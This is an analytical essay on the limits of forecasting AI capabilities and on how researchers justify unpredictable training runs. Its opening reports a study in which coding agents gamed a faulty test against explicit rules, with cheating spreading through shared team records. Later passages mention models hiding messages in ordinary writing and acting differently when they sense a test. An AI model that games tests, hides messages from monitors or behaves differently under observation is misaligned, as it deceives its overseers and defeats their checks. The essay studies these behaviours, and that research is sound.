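In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated.

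Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the members' earlier submissions. Only 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 per cent did when it contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Rejecting cheats did not always prevent later ones. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A single sentence could also affect how often agents cheated. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty record and no such sentence.

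The effect also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Someone who knew only the headline figure of 94 per cent would have forecast both results badly.

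Vaid's experiments are more about agents' willingness to cheat than their ability, since some agents had already cheated on their own. But Vaid notes that the record may also have given agents a working method. A group could change what its members can do in this way.

This looks like a practical limit. Testers can put agents in groups and measure what happens, and Vaid committed to a prediction interval for each hypothesis before each experiment. But testers can try only a few of the many possible combinations of models, tasks, messages and records.

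Large groups may even be easier to forecast than small ones. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of language-model agents in which random pairs each chose one of two words and gained points if they matched. When the words were "her" and "his", populations based on two models settled on "her" and those based on two others settled on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, so testing one agent would not have revealed this difference. But above a certain size, populations with the same model and word pair always settled on the same word if they reached agreement, as an equation for infinitely large populations predicted. That size ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words.

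*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a similar regularity. A curve of the same simple shape described how agents responded to the majority's opinion in groups of 20 to 500, and larger groups were at least as prone to collective misalignment as smaller ones.

So the reply about averages partly works for groups too, but it works best in very simple settings. Flint and colleagues first had to measure how a model responds to every possible memory of its recent rounds. They could do that for a game with two words, but nobody could do it for a team of agents writing software.

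### Capabilities that nobody has named

An average has to be an average of something, and forecasters have nothing to average for a task that nobody has considered.

Forecasts could not cover GPT-2's ability to summarize text when prompted with "TL;DR" until people noticed it in the model's output. They found in the same way that the model would translate a French sentence if they wrote "French sentence:" before it and "English sentence:" after it. Holtzman and colleagues point out that an odd gap between two benchmark scores can suggest where to look, but people still have to examine the model's output to find such behaviors.

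Holtzman and colleagues also imagine a model that can hide a message in whatever else it is writing. The main question is whether the model can do this while writing a poem, a program or a news summary, and a benchmark for hidden messages alone would not answer it. If there were 20 such behaviours and 200 ordinary tasks, testers would have 4,000 pairs to check.

The limit on forecasting any single capability is practical. "TL;DR" was common on the internet, so a researcher could have thought of trying it as a prompt before GPT-2 existed. But nobody could know that a list of a future model's capabilities was complete.

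Statistics can say something about how many surprises remain. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet recorded, using a formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If people sort 1,000 of a model's outputs by behaviour and 20 kinds of behaviour occur only once, the next output has about a 2 per cent chance of showing a new kind. This estimate assumes that the model is being used in the same sort of way and that the people sorting would recognise a new behaviour. It does not predict what the new behaviour will be.

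### Methods that do not exist yet

A model's capabilities also depend on elicitation, which covers the prompting, further training and tools that people use to bring them out. If s(m) is a model's score on a task with method m, then

best achievable score = the largest s(m) over all possible methods

Testers can only find the best score a model reaches with the methods they know. A new method may raise that best score but can never lower it, so a good score is much stronger evidence that a model can do something than a bad score is that it can't. For example, adding "TL;DR" after an article prompted GPT-2 to summarize it, with no change to the model's weights.

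When testers know which task to check, they can finetune the model on examples of it, which often brings out more ability than prompting does. They can also leave a margin in their forecasts for later improvement. Better testing can therefore reduce part of what forecasts miss, but it cannot reveal what a method will look like before someone invents it.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought this sort of ignorance was unavoidable. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for the claim about scientific knowledge: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper also claimed to have proved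 that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the middle step of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it, but this doesn't prove that any such knowledge is coming. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they can't know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, which may be true, but the exam might contain no such questions.

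This objection defeats Popper's claim to have a purely logical proof. It matters less for AI, where plenty of evidence shows that people keep discovering new ways to use models after training. Mises Wire itself accepts that the future will probably bring knowledge that nobody now anticipates.

A more serious difficulty for Popper is that people can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Forecasters could likewise give odds on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem without having a solution themselves. Popper's claim about predictors is also compatible with one laboratory foreseeing what another will find. He also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

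Nobody can state the full content of a discovery before making it. This is the part of Popper's argument that remains, and it is narrow but hard to escape. The limit holds in principle, and it applies to capabilities nobody has named and elicitation methods nobody has invented. Averages help with chaos and, to some extent, with irreducible processes and large groups, but they do not help with this limit. Before GPT-2, a forecaster could have predicted that users would find unplanned uses for language models, and perhaps roughly how many. But a forecaster could not have specified that typing "TL;DR" after an article would prompt a summary without already having made that discovery.

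## Is the search for unplanned behaviour a new scientific attitude?

Researchers can go looking for capabilities that nobody could have specified in advance, and many do. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this marks a change in how scientists regard the things they make. As an argument, the claim runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers used to build things to a specification, and they succeeded when the thing met it.
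2. In research on large models, success often consists in finding something that nobody specified.
3. Researchers know this and seek it deliberately.
4. They would do so even if their field were older and had a better theory.
5. So their attitude to what they make has changed.

In Communications of the ACM (2022), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati contrasts this attitude with older engineering, remarking that no civil engineer would jump for joy because a bridge built to survive hurricanes also levitates on alternate Saturdays. He thinks the study of large trained systems is becoming a kind of natural science, "even if an ersatz one", because researchers observe what the systems seem able to do.

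### Language models as things to explore

Holtzman and colleagues make the fullest case that AI research has changed in this way. They write that language research used to be an engineering discipline in which people stacked one building block on another, and that it is now arguably a science of complex systems in which researchers seek out emergent behaviours "to support previously unimagined use cases". Their main example is copying, which transformers do without the special mechanism that See and colleagues had built for it. Researchers also designed many architectures to use longer texts, but the resulting models often did not use the distant passages. By contrast, Google's 2018 model BERT could do much of the work of a database of facts, although nobody had trained it for that task.

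In their thought experiment, a company releases a model called the Newformer, and independent laboratories confirm that it beats every transformer on most benchmarks. It has no attention heads. Its training data are public, but training cost so much that nobody, including the company, can afford to repeat it, and smaller versions lack the interesting behaviour.

Researchers could not retrain the Newformer without one ingredient to find out what that ingredient contributes, and their tools for reading attention heads would be useless. They would have to study its behaviour, for example whether it repeats phrases more often than its training text does or copies its input when it paraphrases. Holtzman and colleagues think a milder version of this has already happened. When transformers replaced LSTMs, researchers could no longer use their methods for looking inside the older networks, and they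 still have no theory of how those networks worked.

They therefore propose a systematic catalogue of behaviours. By a behaviour they mean a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, such as whether the output will get stuck in a loop. A good rule is short and removes a lot of uncertainty, so the aim is to find the rule with the lowest value of

length of the rule + α × uncertainty that remains about the output

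where α is larger when there are more outputs to explain. Suppose a model gets stuck in half of 1,000 outputs, and looping is all that matters. Without a rule, it takes 1,000 bits to record which outputs loop. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time reduces this to about 470 bits. If the rule itself takes 200 bits to write down, the total is 670, and the rule is worth having.

This makes their position less radical than the phrase about unimagined uses suggests. They want to find surprising behaviour partly to explain it, and each good rule makes the model less surprising. The Newformer is also an extreme case, because they stipulate that researchers can learn nothing from small versions. Researchers have learned a good deal from real small models, for instance about how attention heads learn to copy. Their paper states a position, so it does not count how many researchers look for unplanned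 behaviour.

Havlík thinks neural networks are new because people made them without fully understanding them. Scientists have always met phenomena they did not understand, but they found those phenomena in nature. He calls the new situation "creation without understanding", though he immediately adds that the phrase is somewhat exaggerated, since developers were deliberately trying to build such models. He also thinks that other sciences face the same difficulty when they study emergent phenomena. His account therefore supports the claim that developers lack understanding, but not the claim that they have come to value surprise.

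### Surprise as success in nanotechnology

The idea that surprise could be a sign of success is older than large language models. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) applied it to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. They wrote that the engineers of the future will "know they are successful when they are surprised by their own creations".

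They trace this attitude to a 1948 lecture at Caltech by the mathematician John von Neumann. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown how networks of idealised neurons could compute, and people took this to mean that a network could produce any behaviour that someone could describe completely in finitely many words. Von Neumann asked whether anyone could describe our most complex behaviours this way. We can say what makes two differently drawn figures both triangles, but we may not be able to describe our whole capacity to see that one thing looks like another. In that case, he conjectured, the simplest description of the behaviour may be a description of the network that produces it.

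A language model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A table listing its response to every possible prompt of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would need 50,000^1,000 rows, or about 10^4,699. The model's structure is far simpler than the table. But a table is a poor way to describe behaviour, and Holtzman and colleagues are in effect betting that people can find much shorter descriptions of the parts that matter.

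If von Neumann was right, writing a full specification would be harder than building the structure, so an engineer has to build it first and then find out what it can do. Dupuy and Grinbaum add that anyone who wants to reproduce life must reproduce its capacity to become more complex, so an engineer with that goal who was never surprised would have failed.

The argument is weak where it moves from an incomplete specification to a welcome surprise. Nobody can define in words what a cat looks like, but the developers of an image classifier can specify the task by example, using labelled photographs, and count the classifier as a success if it labels new ones correctly. Similarly, a company that wants a model to write good programs can test whether the programs run without defining good programming. Von Neumann's conjecture explains why engineers would use tests instead of definitions, but it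 gives them no reason to be pleased when a model does something else, unless they wanted novelty.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argued in 1958 that modern scientists had begun to "act into nature" as well as observe it and make objects from its materials. They were starting processes that would never have occurred without them and whose outcomes nobody could know. Arendt quoted a scientist who had said seriously that he did not know what he was doing when he did basic research. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that if people lose control of their creations, it will be "by design".

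Arendt's account fits the training of a large model, since developers start a process and wait to see what it produces. But this fit weakens the case that AI brought a new attitude, because Arendt already saw one in the science of the 1950s. She was also describing what scientists did, and someone can start an unpredictable process while wishing it were predictable. Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that most nanotechnology in 2005 did not involve complex systems. It produced new materials, whose main danger was toxicity. They were writing about an ambition, which they thought could do harm whether or not anyone achieved it.

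In *Self-Assembly, Self-Organization*, the historian and philosopher of chemistry Bensaude-Vincent (2006) distinguishes three strategies nanotechnologists use to get molecules to assemble themselves. Some researchers borrow parts from living cells, such as strands of DNA, and want strict control over the result. Others imitate how nature builds things and have to be prepared for unexpected results. A third group combines the two approaches and, in her words, "explicitly aims at losing control".

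Bensaude-Vincent's example of the third strategy is the engineer Carlo Montemagno's plan to put ion channels into artificial membranes, so that the membranes would respond to stimulation like nerve cells and produce emergent properties. Montemagno was giving up control over how the parts would interact, but he still had a clear purpose for the whole, which was to recognise patterns in incomplete data. Her remark about control is not independent evidence either, because she draws the idea from Dupuy's earlier work.

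She also notes that ordinary chemists have long been in a similar position. They cannot see or handle the molecules they use, so they set up the conditions and let the molecules combine on their own. The chemist and writer Primo Levi compared them to blind elephants in a jeweller's workshop. Bensaude-Vincent compares someone who works with self-assembling matter to a ship's pilot, who has to adapt to wind and water but still has a destination.

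Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, describes a change in what counts as a result. Scientists writing a classical research article state a hypothesis and assess it against evidence, whereas those in nanotechnology typically report that they can now do something, such as pass a current through a molecule. The test is whether they can do it again reliably. In one case, the researchers offered a mechanism only because the journal's reviewers asked for one. On Nordmann's account, researchers who can reliably bring about an effect have little need to understand it.

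Much research on language models has the same form, with a benchmark score in place of a current. But Nordmann describes indifference to explanation, not a taste for surprise. A surprise that nobody can repeat would be worthless by this standard. He also thinks this attitude leaves researchers badly placed to discuss what they cannot control, because their articles report successes and omit the struggle to achieve them. He does not regard nanotechnology as a scientific revolution, and says it is probably good that none has happened.

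### Older searches for the unexpected

Engineers and scientists in the past often did not know what they were looking for, though the contrast with the past depends on the claim that they did. In 1997 the historian Friedrich Steinle described what he called exploratory experimentation, which scientists practise when they have no theory of a subject and perhaps not even the right concepts. They vary one condition after another and look for stable patterns. In the 1730s Charles Dufay rubbed many materials and recorded which attracted or repelled one another. They fell into two classes, one including glass and the other amber, and he concluded that there were two kinds of electricity. He could not have set out to test that idea, because the distinction came from the experiments.

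Steam engines are a different sort of precedent. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the laws of thermodynamics became apparent only after a long and confusing period in which people built and improved steam engines. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Nordmann points out that the engine worked well in the meantime because its builders had good practical knowledge of valves and pumps. They had no theory of why it worked, but they knew what it was for, which was at first to pump water out of mines.

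Drug screening is similar. In 1909 Sahachiro Hata, who worked in Paul Ehrlich's laboratory in Frankfurt, tested one arsenic compound after another on infected animals and found that number 606 worked against syphilis. The researchers knew what result they wanted but could not have predicted which compound would produce it.

The closest precedent is artificial life, a field that tries to produce lifelike processes in computers. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself, and let the copies mutate and compete for space in computer memory. Soon parasites appeared that were only 45 instructions long and reproduced by using their neighbours' code. Ray had built the system to see what would evolve, and had not specified parasites in advance.

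In 1999 Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère, who worked in this field, made surprise part of a formal test for emergence with three conditions. First, a designer describes the system in one language, in terms of local interactions between its parts. Second, an observer who knows the design describes the overall behaviour in a different language. Third, the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. A language model easily meets these conditions if the designer's language deals with weights and the observer's with summaries and translations. Researchers can use the test to identify emergence whether or not they wanted it.

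Surprises are also common where nobody wanted them. In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, in which programs improve by mutation and selection. In one anecdote, the experimenter rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, and they evolved to be tall and fall over instead of learning to walk. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with 26 anecdotes from machine learning, 16 of which are new accounts by the scientists involved.

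A well-known case of unplanned behaviour is Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, and players learn to make shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. Some thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. Over 40 days, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the corner patterns that people had refined for centuries, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

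AlphaGo's designers had specified that the program should win, but not how, and Move 37 surprised them. Other anecdotes in the collection follow the same pattern with a worse outcome, because the program satisfies the letter of a task in a way its designers never intended. Dharna and colleagues deliberately left out most demonstrations that researchers had staged to provoke bad behaviour, and concentrated on surprises that arose during work on something else. The collection is therefore good evidence that trained systems surprise experts, but poor evidence that the experts were seeking surprise. Because the anecdotes were chosen, they also cannot show how often such events occur.

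| Case | What people wanted | What they did not know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Dufay's electrical experiments | Stable patterns of attraction and repulsion | The patterns, and the concepts needed to state them |
| Steam engines | A machine to pump water | Why heat could do the work |
| Ehrlich's drug screening | A cure for syphilis | Which compound would work |
| Ray's artificial life | New kinds of digital organism | What would evolve |
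| AlphaGo | To win at Go | Which moves would do it |
| A general language model | A low loss and a broadly useful model | Many of the tasks it could do, and how it would do them |

The makers of general language models cannot fully explain them, just as the makers of the steam engine could not fully explain it. They also did not know everything the models would do, as was the case with Ray's organisms. Arguments about whether AI research is scientific often fail to distinguish these two kinds of ignorance.

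### The quarrel over alchemy

Machine-learning researchers had this argument in public at the end of 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a leading conference, for an older paper that had proved its worth. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers increasingly relied on tricks that worked well but nobody understood.

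Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Facebook, found Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He compared criticising deep learning for its lack of theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot. He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complex ones only when they become useful.

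LeCun also drew a warning from the field's history. Researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because there was no mathematical guarantee that training would reach a good solution, even though the networks already worked well in practice. They used methods they could prove things about instead. LeCun compared this to a man who looks for his lost keys under a street lamp, knowing he lost them somewhere else.

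The sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed up the work. He said the main problem was teaching, because newcomers could not learn from experts who talked only about entire models. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht and Rahimi (2017) wrote that they wanted better experiments more than new mathematics. They asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention", and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

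One of Recht and Rahimi's examples concerns gradient descent. Developers adjust a model's architecture until the usual training methods can fit it. A different method may then reach a low training error sooner but do worse on new data. This doesn't show that the usual method has some special power to learn, because developers have selected models that suit it. In another example from their speech, a tiny change in rounding ruined a training run. A colleague found that the change had turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero, and Recht and Rahimi withdrew the example as evidence against the algorithm. It still illustrates their point, because a simple check removed the mystery.

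Other people questioned the historical comparisons. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens alchemy to cryptography before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods gave it a theory, and notes that alchemists apparently made many useful discoveries. In VentureBeat, a critic named Gilbert objected to LeCun's precedents because engineers had based those inventions on natural science, whereas deep learning rests on a metaphor about the brain. Nordmann's account of the steam engine counts against this, since the engine's builders relied on craft knowledge. The objection still has some merit, because nobody can explain the weights of a language model the way those builders could explain each valve.

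LeCun's examples answer the complaint that researchers use things they do not understand, but not the claim that researchers now look for behaviour they did not specify, because Watt did not run his engine in the hope of discovering unexpected uses for it. The two sides in 2017 disagreed about how much ignorance a field should tolerate while it makes progress, not about the search for unspecified behaviour.

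Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three kinds of rigour. Conceptual rigour means clear terms, epistemic rigour means establishing scientific knowledge, and operational rigour means that systems work reliably. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks deep learning has prioritised operational rigour. As a result, exploratory research, which looks for phenomena without a fixed hypothesis, is more common than confirmatory research, which tests one stated beforehand.

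Nguyen begins from the view that reliable technology typically comes from theoretical understanding, which LeCun's examples put in doubt. More usefully, he points out that many earlier approaches to AI had a firm mathematical basis, and that researchers turned away from them because large-scale experiments produced better systems. The field used to have more theory relative to its methods and gave some of it up for performance, so its youth does not fully explain the lack of theory now. But more than a century passed between Newcomen's steam engine and Carnot's theory of heat engines, and modern deep learning is about fifteen years old, so it is too early to say that a theory will not come.

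Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, complain that developers treat a finished model as a given and patch whatever they dislike. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for the word "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This changed the pictures but not the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why training produced the bias.

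They compare current practice with medicine before the germ theory of disease and with early aviation. Aircraft designers proceeded by trial and error until the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel, and a full theory came later. They think such periods end only when somebody works out the mechanism, however much the tinkering improves. A few chosen examples cannot establish that as a general rule, but the Wright brothers are a good model for what Recht and Rahimi were asking for, since careful measurement helped the brothers long before a theory did.

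Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a model's properties, then intervene while training is going wrong, and eventually design models. Design here means fixing the desired properties in advance and constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them, which is the old engineering ideal of building to a specification. Some of this work has begun. For example, partly trained versions of a model are a better guide than smaller finished models to which texts the finished model will memorise. These goals suggest that at least some of the people who study unplanned behaviour most closely want there to be much less of it.

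### Method, aim and tolerance for ignorance

AI researchers have clearly changed their methods, though an attitude can also change in other ways, and the evidence is different for each. They used to build a mechanism for each task, and now they often train a general model and probe it. This approach is not new to science, as Dufay's experiments show. Holtzman and colleagues think language models are easier to explore than most complex systems, because researchers can store a model and repeat an experiment exactly, without observation affecting the result. Exact repetition is still an advantage, but the claim about observation is now doubtful, because recent models sometimes treat a situation as a test and may behave differently when they do.

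A change of aim is harder to establish, partly because "seeking" unplanned behaviour is ambiguous. A safety tester searches hard for unexpected capabilities but hopes to find none, while someone who tries odd prompts on a new model may be delighted by whatever turns up. One way to tell the aims apart is to ask whether the researchers would be disappointed if a model did everything they had planned and nothing else. Ray would have been, and so would people who work on open-ended systems today, but the AlphaGo team would not. Developers of large models fall in between. They want capabilities they have not listed, because a general-purpose product is worth more if it can handle tasks that nobody thought of. But they also set targets for loss and for particular benchmarks, and increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach models specific things such as mathematics and programming.

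So the aim has partly changed. Developers will now pay for a very large training run without knowing everything the model will be able to do, which would have been strange in most earlier engineering. They hope the model will be useful, and surprise is mostly a by-product. Decades ago, artificial-life researchers went further and sought surprise itself, though on a much smaller scale and with programs that hardly anyone depended on.

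The clearest change is that people in machine learning now tolerate more ignorance about their methods. By LeCun's account, the field once refused to use neural networks because it could not prove that they would work, and it now builds nearly everything on them. Other fields have long been as tolerant. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. This tolerance is therefore new only to machine learning, where Rahimi, Nguyen, Biderman and others want to limit it.

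These precedents are less reassuring than LeCun supposed in one respect. People who took aspirin did not know how it worked, but they knew what they were taking it for, and doctors could check whether it helped. Developers of a general language model only partly understand how it works and only partly know what it can do, yet they release it to the public. Artificial-life researchers accepted the same gaps in their knowledge, but their organisms stayed inside the computer.

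## How researchers justify work whose results they cannot foresee

People who train large models without knowing all the capabilities the models will have usually defend the practice with five arguments. First, scaling has produced good results so far, so it will again. Second, nobody can plan a discovery. Third, how people found a result does not matter if they can check it. Fourth, it is better to discover dangers early in a laboratory than later outside one. Fifth, if one laboratory stops, another will do the same work.

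Some of these arguments give a reason to believe something, such as a theorem that a model has proved, while others give a reason to do something, such as starting a training run. Evidence can justify a belief, but justifying an action also requires weighing its possible benefits against its possible harms, including harms to people who had no say in it. A justified belief can even count against an action. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to express alarm at the speed of AI development. They were alarmed because they believed the models' results. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves how worrying this speed is.

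### A bet with a hidden probability

Suppose a project costs 1 unit and has a 5 per cent chance of a gain worth 100. Then

expected value = 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4

On average the project is well worth doing, although it fails 19 times out of 20. Now suppose it also has some probability q of causing a loss of 1,000:

expected value = 4 − 1,000 × q

| Probability of the loss (q) | Expected value |
|---|---|
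| 0 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 0.4% | 0 |
| 1% | −6 |
| 5% | −46 |

If q, the probability of disaster, is above 0.4 per cent, the project does more harm than good on average. But developers of an unpredictable system do not know q. If they put it at 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, they will expect to gain 3 when they should expect to lose 6. To be reasonably confident from experience that q is below 0.4 per cent, a developer would need to complete about 748 similar projects without a disaster. Even if q were 0.4 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of a run that long.

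A defender of the project can fairly reply that unpredictable systems can also produce unforeseen gains. If there is a probability u of an unforeseen gain of 1,000, the expected value becomes 4 + 1,000 × (u − q), and not knowing u or q gives no reason to prefer going ahead or stopping. To overcome this reply, a critic needs to show some difference between the loss and the gain, for example that the loss would be permanent, whereas a missed gain would still be available in ten years.

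Expected value also depends on who bears the loss. If a company keeps the whole gain but would bear only a tenth of the loss, its expected value is 4 − 100 × q, which is positive as long as q is below 4 per cent. When q is between 0.4 and 4 per cent, the company can expect to gain from the project even though society as a whole can expect to lose.

Each of the five arguments bears on a different part of this calculation.

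| Argument | What it can justify | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling has kept paying | A belief about the next model, and through it part of the case for training one | The 5 per cent |
| Nobody can plan a discovery | An action: searching without a fixed goal | The gain of 100, which nobody can describe beforehand |
| A checked result stands, however people found it | A belief in that result | Nowhere, because the result exists only after the bet |
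| Dangers are better found early | An action: looking for them | The size and probability of the loss |
| Others will do it anyway | An action, if it justifies anything | How much difference the project makes |

### The record of scaling

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a pattern that recurred across 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which improved for a while and then stalled. A more general method that used far more computation eventually overtook it. That method was massive search in chess, search combined with learning in Go, and learning from data in speech and image recognition. Sutton advised researchers to rely on search and learning because these methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper. The scaling hypothesis, which the essayist Gwern Branwen set out in 2020, is the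 stronger claim that once developers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it.

As a justification for the next training run, the argument looks like this:

1. Larger runs of general methods have repeatedly produced valuable capabilities that smaller runs lacked.
2. The next run will resemble the earlier ones in the ways that mattered.
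3. So the next run will probably produce valuable capabilities too.

The second premise raises the old problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Past experience cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. In daily life this hardly matters, because the cases are so alike. If a machine has passed ten tests out of ten, a rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that it will pass the next as

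(successes + 1) / (trials + 2) = 11/12

or about 92 per cent. But the rule treats the trials as interchangeable, like draws from one urn. Adding numbers, summarising an article and proving a theorem are not interchangeable, and success at two of them says little about the third.

The record also looks very different depending on whether one counts only the solved problems or all the problems the AI was given. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, adds that the AI solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received, so it must have received more than 3,720. The announced solutions support a forecast that the next model will solve something important, but the unsolved problems matter more when forecasting whether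 it will solve a particular one.

Experts who know this record well still draw different conclusions from it. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Aaronson (2026), writing within ten days of Fortnow, says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that nobody knows whether a proof will come tomorrow, next month or in a year.

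An opaque model makes induction harder still, because nobody can say which similarities between old and new cases affect its output. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that learned to infer the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. Its makers used 2,000 simulated universes and around a million galaxies. But a network trained on galaxies from one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Both sets represented the same kind of object, yet a long run of successes on one did not indicate that the network would fail on the other.

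Sceptics' predictions rely on induction too, and can also be wrong. In a 2022 article, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that his dream of an AI that could fill in and verify the details of his proofs was a long way off. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he didn't imagine that AI would be finding the proofs itself less than five years later. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, though he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

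The argument from the track record works best when researchers bet on many attempts at once. A success rate of 5 per cent gives little reason to believe that a model will solve a given problem, but it can be an excellent reason to let the model try if each success is worth 100 times the resources an attempt uses. The record is much less useful for estimating q, the probability of disaster, because a disaster that happens once in 200 projects will be missing from most short records.

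### Discovery without a plan

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic defence of unplanned research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle together. If each watches the others and responds to every new piece that fits, they will finish far sooner than under a supervisor who tells each of them what to do. No supervisor could know the next step in advance, because science advances "only by essentially unpredictable steps", and its practical benefits are harder still to predict. As an example, Polanyi recalled a radio programme in January 1945 on which he and Bertrand Russell were asked to name a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb, which Polanyi counted as such a use, exploded six months later.

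In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious goals mislead because the steps that lead to them often do not resemble them, so people who accept only visible progress will reject those steps. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among random variations, Stanley chose a picture resembling an alien's face and ended up with a car. The alien's eyes had become the wheels, but nobody who wanted a car would have started with the alien.

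Lehman and Stanley had also tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze full of misleading dead ends. When they rewarded robots for getting close to the exit, a robot found a way out in 3 of 40 runs. When they rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new, a robot found a way out in 39 of 40.

Researchers now want to build systems that go on making discoveries in this way. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), define such a system by its effect on an observer. The system produces a series of things, which might be designs, strategies or theorems. The observer studies the first t of them and tries to predict product number T. Call the expected error of that prediction error(t, T). The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

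- **Novelty:** however much the observer has already seen, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. For any t and T, some T′ after T has error(t, T′) > error(t, T).
- **Learnability:** seeing more of the series makes any given future product easier to predict. If t′ lies between t and T, then error(t′, T) < error(t, T).

A machine that repeats itself fails the test for novelty. A series of coin tosses fails the tests for both novelty and learnability, because the hundredth toss is no harder to predict than the second, and watching more tosses doesn't help. Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained once on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended by this definition either, since an observer would eventually learn what it produces. The definition is a better fit for systems that keep setting themselves new tasks than for an ordinary pretraining run.

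It also fits some things that nobody would call creative. Imagine a marker that moves one step left or right each second, depending on the toss of a coin. The best prediction of its future position is its present position, and the expected squared error is

error(t, T) = T − t

After an observer has seen 10 moves of an aimless random walk, the error is 10 for predicting the marker's position at move 20 and 20 for predicting its position at move 30. The series is novel because the error is larger for later positions. After 15 moves, the error for move 20 has dropped to 5, so the series is also learnable. The random walk therefore passes both tests if the observer measures error in this way. The definition describes how surprise changes over time, but whoever chooses what the observer predicts must judge whether the surprises are worthwhile.

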